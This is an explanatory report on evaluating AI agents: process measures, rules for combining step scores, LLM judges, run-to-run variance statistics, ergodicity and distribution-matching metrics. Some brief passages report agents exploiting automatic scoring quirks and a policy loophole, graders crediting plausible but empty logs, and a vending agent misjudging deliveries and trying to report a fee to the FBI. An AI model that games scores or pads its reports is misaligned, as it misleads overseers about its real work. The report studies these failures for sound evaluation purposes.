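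| LongCat-2.0 | 0.572 | 0.478 | 0.888 | 0.928 | 0.52 | 5.4 |

The other models were GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.7 Code and DeepSeek V4 Pro. All seven scored well on execution (0.880 to 0.967) but differed more on the other two measures. The weak point also varied with the type of task. When agents wrote code for graphics chips, they struggled to find good solutions but kept the gains they made. When they developed machine-learning models, nearly every version ran, but they scored only 0.743 on feedback control.

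Li and colleagues conclude that current agents work more like engineers optimising a system than like independent researchers. They examined the best solution from each model on each task, 252 in all, and judged only three to be novel approaches. Sixteen exploited a quirk of the automatic scoring. This is a problem for every measure calculated from those scores, because an exploit looks like sudden progress.

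The study also tested whether agents benefit from what they learn during a run. About halfway through each run, the researchers made two copies, erased the agent's memory, notes and code comments in one, and compared the next version each copy saved. Six of the seven models did better with their memory intact, with gains from 0.036 for Opus 4.7 to 0.145 for LongCat-2.0. Kimi K2.7 Code did slightly worse with memory on average, although memory helped it on 17 tasks and hurt it on 10. Memory sometimes preserved a mistake, as when DeepSeek V4 Pro tried a strong algorithm, measured it as slow and gave up on it. The copy without that memory tried the algorithm again, implemented it correctly and overtook the original.

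The process measures helped identify a weakness that DeepSeek V4 Pro could fix. On average, the model retained only 80 percent of its best score. When Li and colleagues had it write down lessons from one task and use them on others, the lessons emphasized checking results and undoing harmful changes. The number of runs that scored zero fell from 13 of 57 to none.

### Recovery needs a setback

Gemini 3.1 Pro had a better feedback control score than GPT-5.5, although GPT-5.5 recovered from setbacks about twice as well. Because Gemini saved few versions, it had about one setback in every six runs, compared with more than one per run for GPT-5.5. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't assess recovery in a run with few or no setbacks, and that a short, steadily rising run may score highly without showing that the agent can recover. It would be clearer to leave the recovery score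 blank for such runs and publish the number of setbacks beside the average.

The formula can also penalize an agent for continuing to improve after an incomplete recovery. Suppose a score falls from 0.80 to 0.40 and the next version brings it back to 0.76. Recovery is then 0.9. If the agent keeps working and reaches 0.78 nine versions later, the formula uses that higher score but divides by 10, so recovery drops to 0.095.

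Counting saved versions instead of hours also favours agents that save rarely. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 7.5 builds before each saved version and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.5. Gemini's work before its first save can't lower its solution framing score, because the curve starts at that save.

Evaluators can measure recovery fairly by causing the setback themselves, so that every agent that gets far enough faces the same obstacle. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) does this with simulated computer-security tasks in which the agent's preferred route sometimes fails, with either a clear or an ambiguous error, while a six-step alternative always works.

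Some agents fail before they reach the point where recovery is tested, so their failures don't measure recovery. Shao and colleagues found a similar problem with a task meant to test memory. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed only 5 of 15 runs, but in 9 of the 10 failures it had never found the value it was supposed to remember, so forgetting wasn't the cause. In a larger experiment with 87 matched pairs of runs, a hint about which services were websites and which was a remote login raised the share of runs that found the value from 66 to 95 percent. The same hint had the opposite effect with Gemini 3.7 Flash, so a diagnosis from one generation of a model may not hold for the next.

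### Last, average or minimum

Evaluators that score every step also need a rule for combining the scores. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) compared three rules on agents that state their confidence, from 0 to 1, at each step. The rules took the last value, the average or the minimum as the confidence for the whole run. The table shows the results for a standard agent with no special method for handling uncertainty. A higher AUC again means better separation, here between successful and failed runs. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the actual success rate, so lower is better.

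| Rule | AUC, ALFWorld | AUC, WebShop | Calibration error, ALFWorld | Calibration error, WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.913 | 0.863 | 0.306 | 0.335 |
| Average | 0.783 | 0.758 | 0.286 | 0.342 |
| Minimum | 0.667 | 0.608 | 0.255 | 0.329 |

The last value separated successes from failures best for all seven methods tested, in both environments. This makes sense because by the last step an agent has usually seen whether its plan worked. The minimum had the lowest calibration error in 9 of the 14 comparisons, but these agents were overconfident, and any rule that picks a lower number will bring an overconfident agent's confidence closer to its real success rate. The lower error therefore doesn't show that the weakest step determines the result.

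Each rule also hides a different kind of failure. Suppose the scores measure the quality of each step:

| Step scores | Last | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.1 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.1 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

The last score misses a serious mid-run mistake, such as deleting a file and then restoring it. The average doesn't show whether the agent repaired a mistake, and one disastrous step in a run of 1,000 barely changes it. The minimum doesn't show whether the agent recovered either, and it ranks a run of mediocre steps above a good run with one slip. Multiplying the scores, which Zhang and colleagues also discuss, assumes that every step must be right and that no mistake can be repaired. Fifty steps at 0.95 each give a product of 0.08. The last score suits predicting success, the minimum suits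 rules that allow no exceptions, and the average suits costs that build up at every step.

### Many good paths

The main objection to all these measures is that most tasks have several good solutions, and the evaluator has thought of only some of them. An agent that finds a clean, dry mug on a shelf and puts it on the desk has fully completed the task but reached only one of the four milestones. *DynSTEER* notes that most trajectory evaluations still compare the agent with a single reference path, which penalises legitimate exploration.

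Anthropic prefers to grade the product for this reason, but one of its examples shows that final checks can have the same fault. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected answer. Whether that counts as a good solution depends on whether the evaluator judges it for the customer or the airline. An evaluator would discover such a case by reading the transcript, as Anthropic advises.

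Step grading can also reward work that only looks careful. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) warns that a language model grader may give credit for a plausible log even when the file the agent was supposed to produce doesn't exist. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists several biases that can affect such graders, including a preference for longer trajectories whether or not the extra steps add anything. An agent that announces a plan, lists its checks and reports success at length may therefore score better than one that does the work with little commentary. The problem gets worse if the scores are used as training rewards.

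The best reply to both complaints is to grade the states an agent reaches rather than a prescribed sequence of actions. A grader can check that a mug is clean, for example, without requiring that the agent used the sink, which no one cares about. Shao and colleagues credit a checkpoint only when the record contains evidence for it, such as a server's reply, so attempting the right action isn't enough. *GroundEval* (2026) goes further and replaces the judge with fixed rules, which check facts such as whether the agent had permission to see a document and whether the document existed at that point in the simulation.

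Some requirements concern which actions the agent takes and in what order. Anthropic's sample grader for a refund checks that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed, but it also requires a call to the tool that verifies the customer's identity. Checking identity after paying the refund would defeat the purpose of the check, even though the database would end in the same state. An evaluator can keep a short list of such rules and leave the agent free to choose everything else. To test whether a milestone is necessary, an evaluator can solve the task in two or three different ways and see whether every good solution reaches it.

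### How well language models judge long transcripts

Many milestones need a language model to judge whether the agent has reached them. As the contrast between LPS-BENCH and ATBench suggested, these judges do well when the question is narrow and comes with written criteria. In *ClawTrack* (2026), a judge and human experts scored 50 turns on four qualities using the same detailed instructions, and their scores had a correlation of 0.91. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) gave judges a list of subgoals for each task. Their agreement with people was between 0.84 and 0.92 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. This range somewhat overstates the agreement, because cases that the human raters called ambiguous were counted as agreement.

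Judges are less accurate when they have to interpret what happened. *iOSWorld* (2026) compared a judge with people on 128 runs of a phone-using agent. The judge made no errors about whether the agent had tapped or swiped, but was wrong 13 to 16 percent of the time on questions such as whether a summary was correct. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found a similar pattern in 200 coding runs. Judges agreed strongly with people about which files an agent had read and whether it had damaged its environment, but struggled to decide whether it had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action through a long log. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) gives judges the even harder task of deciding which subgoal each step serves and whether it makes progress, in runs that can last hundreds of steps.

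A good ending also seems to make judges less alert to earlier mistakes. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) cites a result by Mohammadi that judges found only 45 percent of the defects in a trajectory when the final answer was correct. Path measures are most useful for these runs, because the final score counts them as successes. The paper's own judge gave the same verdict 98.2 percent of the time when it reassessed a run, but agreed with τ²-bench's built-in scoring only 56.2 percent of the time. Some of that disagreement may be due to flaws in the benchmark, but rerunning the same judge clearly doesn't show whether its verdicts are right.

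An evaluator can reduce these errors by checking states with code and using the judge only for what code can't check. Anthropic recommends using a separate judge for each quality, allowing judges to answer "Unknown", and regularly comparing their judgments with those of human experts. For long runs, that comparison should include successful runs in which people have already marked the mistakes, because a judge that does well on obvious failures may still miss more than half of these mistakes.

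## Differences between runs: averages, tails and repeated success

Evaluators often run an agent several times and publish the average, which can be a poor guide to a typical run. The original Vending-Bench (Backlund and Petersson, February 2025) gave each model five runs of up to 2,000 messages, starting with $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day. The score was closing net worth, with unsold stock valued at cost. Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged $572, even though four of its five runs failed within days without a single sale. With no sales and a daily fee, those four runs must have ended below $500, so the median run lost money and the average gain came entirely from the fifth.

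The two best models also had runs that collapsed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 and o3-mini $907, but Sonnet made money in only three runs and o3-mini in four. In its shortest run, Sonnet treated an order as delivered when it hadn't arrived, failed to stock the machine, declared the business closed and tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. In its worst run, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages writing its tool calls as ordinary text, which had no effect.

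### Seven summaries of the same ten runs

Suppose an agent starts each of ten runs with 100 and closes them, from worst to best, at

10, 60, 90, 100, 100, 110, 110, 120, 130, 370.

A run counts as a success if it closes at 100 or more, so seven of the ten succeed.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | sum divided by 10 | 120 |
| Median | midpoint of the two middle results | 105 |
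| Geometric mean | tenth root of the product | 91 |
| Value-at-risk, 20 percent level | best of the worst two results | 60 |
| Tail average (CVaR), worst 20 percent | average of the worst two results | 35 |
| pass@3 | chance that at least one of 3 runs succeeds | 99% |
| pass^3 | chance that all of 3 runs succeed | 29% |

The run that closed at 370 raises the mean to 120, while the other nine average 92. The median would stay at 105 even if the worst run had closed at zero. The geometric mean depends on proportional changes, so a run that loses nine tenths of its money cancels one that multiplies its money by ten. It is zero if any run ends at zero. It has no sensible value if a run ends in debt, as some did in E-Commerce Bench.

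*Value-at-risk* is the best result among the worst cases, here 60. Finance usually states it as a loss, here 40. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) describes value-at-risk as the smallest loss in the worst cases and the tail average as the expected loss in them. If the worst run had closed at 50 instead of 10, the value-at-risk would still be 60, but the tail average would rise from 35 to 55.

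Tasche (2002) objects in *Expected Shortfall and Beyond* that value-at-risk also fails to reward diversification. Suppose an agent managing 100 has a 4 percent chance of losing it all and otherwise loses nothing. At the 5 percent level, its value-at-risk is zero. If the owner instead splits the 100 equally between two such agents that fail independently, the chance of losing everything drops from 4 percent to 0.16 percent. Yet the value-at-risk rises to 50, because the chance of losing at least that much is now 7.8 percent. The tail average improves from a loss of 80 to 52.

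That calculation averages exactly the worst 5 percent of cases. For the single agent, these are the 4 percent with a loss of 100 and another 1 percent with no loss. Chan and colleagues instead define the tail average as the mean of all results at or below the value-at-risk. Every result for this agent qualifies, so their formula gives a loss of 4. The two definitions agree when results vary continuously, but they can differ when several runs have the same result, which is common in small sets of runs.

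For the last two rows of the table, suppose c of m runs succeeded, and let C(a, b) be the number of ways to choose b items from a. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k) and pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k).

There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten runs. All three fail in one of them and all three succeed in 35, so the estimate of pass^3 is 35/120, or 29 percent. Cubing the success rate of 0.7 would give 34 percent. Cubing overestimates pass^3 on average because the success rate is itself an estimate from a few runs.

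### A bet that grows on average and shrinks in most runs

The mean and the median can move in opposite directions as runs get longer. Suppose an agent bets its whole balance on a fair coin in every round, gaining 50 percent on heads and losing 40 percent on tails. The expected factor per round is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But one head and one tail together multiply the balance by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the typical factor per round is the square root of 0.9, or about 0.95. For a starting balance of 100, the results are:

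| Rounds | Mean balance | Median balance | Chance of ending ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 110 | 90 | 25% |
| 10 | 163 | 59 | 38% |
| 100 | 13,150 | 0.5 | 14% |

After 100 rounds, more than half of the mean comes from runs with at least 71 heads, which occur about once in 62,000 runs. An evaluator who did a hundred runs would almost certainly see none of them and would measure an average far below 13,150. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023) simulated ten agents for 1,000 rounds, and all ten finished with less than they started with. Only about one run in 7,000 ends with a gain after that many rounds.

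A process like this is *non-ergodic*, meaning that the average over many runs differs from the average over one very long run. Reinforcement learning usually maximises the expected return. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues argue in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) that this is the wrong objective when rewards are non-ergodic and the owner cares how an individual agent performs once deployed. *Beyond expected value* (2025) uses the geometric mean as a training objective for the same reason.

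The school of thought called *ergodicity economics* applies this argument to people. In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, Peters and Adamou (2018) argue that a gambler should care about the long-run growth of their own wealth, and that an average over imagined copies of the gambler is irrelevant. The gambler should refuse to bet everything, but could stake a quarter of the balance each time. Each round would then multiply the balance by 1.125 or 0.9, and the typical balance would grow by 0.6 percent per round. Peters and Adamou accept that an average over many people matters if those people can pool their resources. Three gamblers with separate coins who shared their money equally after every round would gain about 1.6 percent per round in the long run, although each would lose 5 percent per round alone.

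The main reply comes from *expected utility theory*, the standard economic account of choice under risk. It assumes that each level of wealth has a subjective value, its utility, and that people choose the option with the highest expected utility. Someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth, for example, would refuse the bet because it lowers the expected logarithm. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) add in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem* that the theory compares the possible results of a choice the person may make only once, so it needs no assumption about averages over time.

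They also give a case where maximising growth leads to an absurd choice. Someone with $10,000 faces three rounds. Option A divides the money by 1,000 every round. Option B multiplies it by ten with a probability of 99.99 percent, and otherwise multiplies it by 10^−200,000, which leaves practically nothing. Option B ends at $10 million more than 99.9 percent of the time, yet A has the higher average growth rate, because the rare disaster dominates the average of the logarithms. The example depends on the small number of rounds, since B would end up below A over a long enough series, which is the situation Peters and Adamou have in mind.

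Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares the theories on a standard investment problem. If shares are expected to return μ with volatility σ, and a safe asset returns r, the best share of wealth to invest in shares is

(μ − r) / (γσ²),

where γ measures aversion to risk. Maximising growth gives the same answer as expected utility only when γ = 1, the case of logarithmic utility. With μ − r at 6 percent and σ at 20 percent, it means borrowing to invest 150 percent of one's wealth. Someone with γ = 3 would invest 50 percent. A rule that sounds cautious in the coin bet is therefore too bold for many people.

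Toda also says that ergodicity economics makes hardly any testable predictions, but Peters and Adamou do predict that people's attitude to risk should change with how gains and losses combine. In *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, participants behaved roughly as if they had linear utility when gains and losses were added to their wealth, and logarithmic utility when they multiplied it. Doctor and colleagues object that the analysis treated every choice as if it paid out immediately, although participants received only a final sum. They add that multiplied gains are harder to judge, which could itself make people more cautious.

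Evaluators don't need to settle this dispute, because both sides accept the arithmetic. The mean is most misleading when an agent repeatedly stakes a large share of its balance, as a trading agent may. It is less misleading for an agent running a vending machine, because the number of customers limits what any run can earn. An owner whose many independent agents share one account can mostly rely on the mean, but an owner with a single agent should look at the median and the tail.

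### Bad endings and deep falls

The tail of final outcomes doesn't measure how far performance fell within each run. Suppose two coding agents each make ten runs on a project where 40 of 100 tests pass at the start. In every run, the first agent reaches 80 passing tests, breaks 60 of them while rewriting the core of the program, and finishes with all 100 passing. The second agent never breaks a test. It climbs steadily to 100 in nine runs but gets stuck at 45 in the tenth, so it has the worse tail of final outcomes.

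| Measure | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tail average of final results, worst 10 percent of runs | 100 | 45 |
| Maximum drawdown, average over the runs | 60 | 0 |

The first agent is better if only the finished program matters, and the second is better if people use the program while the agent works on it. Conditional Expected Drawdown, which averages the drawdowns of the worst runs, also gives 60 for the first agent and 0 for the second, so it doesn't show that the second agent ends badly. The two kinds of measure overlap only when a run loses money.

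Some runs in the original Vending-Bench resembled the second agent's tenth run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sold nothing in at least one run, yet its lowest closing net worth was $476, $24 below its starting balance. An agent that gives up loses only the $2 daily fee, so the failure shows in the gap between $476 and the model's average of $2,218.

A tail can also consist of steps instead of runs. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) scores the risk of each step in an agent's workflow and plots the highest scores. Such a curve doesn't show whether the risky steps came from one run or many, so readers need to know whether a published tail average covers steps or runs.

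### Succeeding every time or at least once

For tasks that an agent either completes or fails, pass@k and pass^k distinguish agents with the same average success rate. Suppose one agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, while another has an even chance of solving each one. Both average 50 percent. With five attempts per task, the first agent scores 50 percent on both pass@5 and pass^5, while the second scores 97 percent on pass@5 and 3 percent on pass^5.

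Real agents fall between these extremes. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, collecting 60,000 trajectories. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4 percent of the tasks on an average attempt, 52.9 percent at least once in five attempts and 15.5 percent in all five. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, the last two figures would have been 88 percent and 0.5 percent, so most of the variation is between tasks. Devstral 2, a stronger model, scored 63.5, 76.2 and 49.1 percent on the same three measures.

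The relative gap between the two measures can be widest on hard tasks. *ORAgentBench* (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro three attempts at each of 107 problems in operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling.

| Difficulty | Average attempt | At least once in three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 39.6% | 56.3% | 21.9% |
| Medium | 28.5% | 43.9% | 14.6% |
| Hard | 13.7% | 32.4% | 2.9% |

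The model solved 11 of the 34 hard problems at least once, but only one of them every time. This suggests that it can solve many of the hard problems, but not consistently.

Retries don't help when an agent fails the same way each time. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) labels its analytical tasks go, divert or stop. On the divert tasks, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero, and the best, GPT-5.6 Luna, reached 0.111. The failures recurred across attempts. On the stop tasks, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 and pass@3 were equal, so it got each task right in all three attempts or in none.

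Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency separately from success. An agent that succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task gets a consistency score of (2p − 1)² on that task. With five attempts, the score is 1 for five successes, 0.36 for four and 0.04 for three. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the score has to be read together with the success rate. Consistency was low for all 15 models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and therefore vary more.

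Setting a model's *temperature*, which controls how randomly it picks each word, to zero doesn't remove the variation. Bjarnason and colleagues still found differences between runs, partly because of rounding and the way servers batch requests. Trajectories often split within the first few percent of the text and then followed different strategies. Unclear instructions may also cause variation, and *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) examines them separately from randomness and changes of plan. They are worth ruling out first because the evaluator can fix them by rewriting the task.

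### What three to five runs can show

Rare failures are easy to miss. If a failure strikes 10 percent of runs, the chance that five independent runs all avoid it is 0.9^5, or 59 percent. Conversely, if n runs are all clean, the highest failure rate compatible with that result at 95 percent confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Clean runs | Chance of missing a 10 percent failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
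|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 63% |
| 5 | 59% | 45% |
| 10 | 35% | 26% |
| 30 | 4% | 10% |

An evaluator needs 299 runs without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent. Five runs are too few even for a tail average over the worst 10 percent, which would cover half a run. The only available estimate of the tail is then the worst result, which tends to get worse with more runs. In the original Vending-Bench, the human player had the highest minimum, $844, but played only once, as the paper acknowledges.

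Most business leaderboards run each model only a few times. E-Commerce Bench and Vending-Bench 2 give each model five runs, and CEO-Bench gives each three. A model with no bankruptcies in five runs could still have a true bankruptcy rate of almost 50 percent, and one with two bankruptcies could have a true rate anywhere from 5 to 85 percent. If two models were equally likely to go bankrupt, and two of their ten runs (five each) ended in bankruptcy, both bankruptcies would belong to the same model 44 percent of the time.

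Differences in average score can be just as uncertain. On the September 2026 leaderboard of Vending-Bench 2, Claude Opus 5 was $245 ahead of Claude Opus 4.7, while the published spreads were $2,094 and $1,181. That lead could easily be due to chance, whether the spreads are standard errors or standard deviations. GPT-6 Astra's lead of $4,333 over Opus 5 is convincing if the spreads are standard deviations, but if they are standard errors, the lead is less than twice its own standard error. Leaderboard publishers should therefore state which measure they use.

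Large sets of tasks reduce the noise in single runs but don't eliminate it. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and its settings. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) summarises their power analysis as showing that it takes about 9 runs to detect a 2-point improvement and about 36 to detect a 1-point improvement.

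More runs can't make up for having too few tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of error. With M tasks and N runs of each, the variance of the average success rate is

(τ² + w/N) / M,

where τ² is the variance of the true success rates between tasks, and w is the average variance of a single attempt at one task. Suppose there are 50 tasks, the average success rate is 50 percent and τ is 0.3, which makes w equal to 0.16. The standard error is 7.1 points with one run per task, 4.9 with five and 4.3 with a hundred. It can never go below 4.2 unless the evaluator adds tasks. This limit applies to claims about similar tasks outside the benchmark, because enough runs can measure performance on the benchmark's own tasks to any precision. In this respect, a business simulation that always uses the same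 year is a benchmark with one task.

### Reporting the best run

An agent's best result tends to improve with the number of runs. If results follow a normal distribution, the best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, the best of ten 1.54 and the best of a hundred 2.51. If two identical agents average $1,000 with a standard deviation of $400, the expected best result is about $1,340 for the agent with three runs and $1,620 for the agent with ten. A table of best results should therefore use the same number of runs for every agent and state that number.

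The best result from several runs is a useful measure when the owner can easily recognise a good attempt and discard the others. A programmer with a reliable test suite can ask for five repairs and keep one that works, so pass@5 is the right measure, reported with the cost of all five attempts. A single success also proves that an agent can do something, which matters when the evaluator is looking for a dangerous ability.

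A shop owner can't discard a failed run, because the money it lost is gone. A best-run figure like CEO-Bench's leaves those losses out. In the best run of the original Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tracked its stock, calculated average daily sales and noticed that it sold more at weekends. The same model's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days, and nobody could have known beforehand which run they would get.

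## Comparing an agent's trajectories with a reference distribution

Most of the measures so far require someone to decide beforehand what counts as bad, such as a low balance, a broken rule or a missed milestone. An evaluator can instead check whether an agent's runs, taken together, resemble a set of trusted reference runs. These could come from skilled people doing the same job, an earlier version of the agent that passed its checks, or logs of normal operation. This approach can catch problems that nobody wrote a rule against, but it also counts improvements on the reference as departures from it.

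### Occupancy and whole trajectories

*Occupancy* is how often, on average, a policy visits each state or takes each action in each state. For runs of T steps, the occupancy of state s and action a is

ρ(s, a) = (1/T) × the sum over all steps t of P(the agent is in s and does a at step t).

Adding up the values for all the actions in a state gives the occupancy of that state. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, use a version that discounts later steps. If r(s, a) is a Markovian reward, the policy affects the expected return only through its occupancy:

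expected return = T × the sum over all s and a of ρ(s, a) × r(s, a).

The *trajectory distribution* contains more information because it gives the probability of every complete run. *Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) writes this probability for language-model agents as a product. The first factor is the probability of the task and the first observation. Each step then contributes two more factors, the probability of the agent's action given the history so far and the probability of the environment's response.

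Suppose a task has one state, two actions (safe and risky) and ten steps. A *committing agent* flips a coin once and repeats the chosen action for the whole run. A *flipping agent* flips a new coin at every step. Both take the risky action in half of their steps on average, so they have the same occupancies and the same expected return under every Markovian reward. For example, if the reward is 1 for a safe action and −3 for a risky one, both have an expected return of −10.

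The committing agent acts riskily in 50 percent of its runs, while the flipping agent does so at least once in 99.9 percent (1 − 0.5^10). The committing agent is therefore much safer if a single risky action can expose a password, but the flipping agent is safer if harm comes only after eight or more risky actions, because it reaches eight in only 5.5 percent of its runs.

Among policies that depend only on the current state, each occupancy belongs to just one policy, so two policies with the same occupancy also produce the same distribution of trajectories. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) shows that, under mild conditions, a policy with memory has a memoryless counterpart with the same occupancy, but the two can produce different distributions of trajectories. The committing agent needs memory because it has to remember its coin flip, and the flipping agent is its memoryless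 counterpart.

Language-model agents reread their own history, so an evaluator who compares only their occupancies can miss such differences. Defining the state as the entire history would solve this problem in theory, but hardly any history would occur twice, so the evaluator could not estimate the occupancies reliably.

### Three ways to measure the difference

Let P be the agent's distribution and Q the reference's, over either state-action pairs or whole runs. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* is

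KL(P ‖ Q) = the sum over all x of P(x) × log [P(x) / Q(x)].

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares how likely a trajectory is under the agent with how likely it is under the reference. It takes the logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities and averages it over the agent's trajectories. The evaluator therefore needs both probabilities or a good estimate of their ratio. The divergence is infinite if the agent can produce a trajectory that has zero probability under the reference.

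The *Wasserstein distance* is the smallest average change that would turn the agent's runs into the reference's:

W(P, Q) = the minimum, over all ways of pairing runs from P with runs from Q, of E[d(x, y)].

Samples of runs are enough to estimate it, but the evaluator must choose d, the distance between two runs.

The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) checks whether runs from the same source resemble each other more than runs from different sources do:

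MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ come from P, y and y′ come from Q, and k measures similarity. This also works with samples, and here the evaluator must choose k.

The table shows all three for the coin-flipping example. The Wasserstein distance counts the steps at which two runs differ, and the similarity k is 1 for identical runs and 0 otherwise.

| Measure | Between occupancies | Between trajectory distributions |
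|---|---|---|
| KL(committing ‖ flipping) | 0 | 6.2 |
| KL(flipping ‖ committing) | 0 | infinite |
| Wasserstein distance | 0 | 3.8 steps |
| MMD² | 0 | 0.50 |

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two agents depends on their order, because the flipping agent can produce any run of the committing agent but can also mix the two actions, which the committing agent never does.

Rare events can have little effect on these measures, even when they are catastrophic. Suppose the reference takes a catastrophic action in one run per million, and the agent does so in one per thousand. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the agent from the reference is then 0.006. If the agent instead differed only in a harmless habit, such as starting with a file search in 60 percent of runs rather than 50 percent, the divergence would be 0.020, more than three times as large.

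The Wasserstein distance multiplies how often an agent deviates from the reference by how large the deviation is. If d is the difference in closing balance, an agent that loses an extra $100,000 in one run out of 1,000 is as far from the reference as one that loses an extra $100 in every run. The evaluator can make catastrophes count for more by choosing a different d, but has to decide how bad each one is. MMD is the least sensitive of the three to rare deviations. If an agent matches the reference in all but one run in 1,000, its MMD² is a millionth of what it would be if every run were like the odd one.

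### Imitation as matching

These comparisons have a longer history as training methods. Ho and Ermon wanted an agent to learn from an expert's recorded trajectories without being given a reward. The existing approach inferred a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour, then trained an agent to maximise it. They proved that if the inferred reward can take any form, this procedure gives the agent exactly the expert's occupancy.

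Exact matching is impractical with a limited number of recordings. Most state-action pairs in a large environment never appear in the recordings, so the agent would have to avoid good actions just because the expert never had a reason to take them. Ho and Ermon's *adversarial imitation learning* instead trains a classifier to distinguish the agent's state-action pairs from the expert's, and trains the agent to make them harder to distinguish. Researchers still use this formulation. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), a study of imitation with several agents, describes it as minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence between occupancies while keeping the agent's actions varied. This divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, so it is always finite.

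*State-marginal matching* compares only the states, and the target doesn't have to come from an expert. In *BRAXLINES*, Gu, Diaz and colleagues (2021) gave a simulated walking robot a target distribution of velocities with two separate peaks, and the robot learned to hop. The classifier that provides the reward keeps changing during training, so the reward can't show whether the agent is getting closer to the target. Gu and colleagues measured progress with the energy distance, which is the MMD² formula with the negative distance between two states as their similarity.

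Some methods use the Wasserstein distance to turn recorded runs into rewards. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that these methods often treat a run as a "bag of states" and ignore the order of the states. A run in which an account balance falls from 120 to 60 would then match one in which it rises from 60 to 120 through the same values.

### Waymo's test of simulated traffic

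Developers of self-driving cars test their software among simulated road users, which must behave like real ones for the results to be useful. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines realism as matching the full distribution of human behaviour. Each simulator entered in the challenge receives a map and about one second of recorded traffic. It then simulates the next eight seconds 32 times, moving up to 128 cars, cyclists and pedestrians.

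The recording contains only one real future for each scene, so the evaluators can't compare two full distributions. They ask instead how probable the simulator made the real future. For each road user and each feature, such as speed, they sort the values from all 32 simulations into a histogram. At each moment they look up the share of simulated values that fall in the same bin as the real value. If p(t) is that share at moment t, the feature's score over n moments is

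[p(1) × p(2) × … × p(n)]^(1/n).

If the share is 40 percent at one moment and 10 percent at the next, the score for those two moments is √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.2. The final realism score is a weighted average of the feature scores. Waymo's *Sim Agents* page lists ten features in the 2025 version. Four describe motion, three interactions such as collisions, and three how road users follow the map, including a new check for running red lights.

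The histogram pools all eight seconds, so a simulated driver doesn't have to brake at the same moment as the real one. Because of this pooling, even a perfect copy doesn't score 1. If a car drives at one speed for four seconds and at another for the next four, each speed makes up only half of the histogram. A set of 32 copies of the real future scored 0.722 in 2023, and the best competitor scored 0.645.

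Results under the 2025 scoring come from Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, and from *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026).

| Simulator | Realism score |
|---|---|
| RLFTSim | 0.7867 |
| TrajTok | 0.7861 |
| SMART-tiny CAT-K | 0.7856 |
| SMART-R1 | 0.7855 |
| UniMM | 0.7839 |
| Everyone keeps the same speed and direction | 0.3985 |

The top four are within 0.0012 of each other. On a separate set of scenes, the standard error of one such score was about 0.0003, so RLFTSim's lead of 0.0006 over TrajTok could be due to chance. Ahmadi and colleagues, who trained RLFTSim on the realism score itself, warn that scores may have levelled off partly because of flaws in the measure. According to Waymo's *Challenges* page, there is no formal competition in 2026, but the leaderboards still accept entries.

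In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse tested the measure by altering real recordings. On scenes without collisions or off-road driving, 32 copies of the real future scored 0.82. Adding one collision to every copy lowered the score to 0.57, but adding a collision at every moment of a single copy barely changed the original score. The collision feature therefore records whether a copy ever has a collision, while the speed feature works more like a record of how much time is spent at each speed, so neither shows when something happened.

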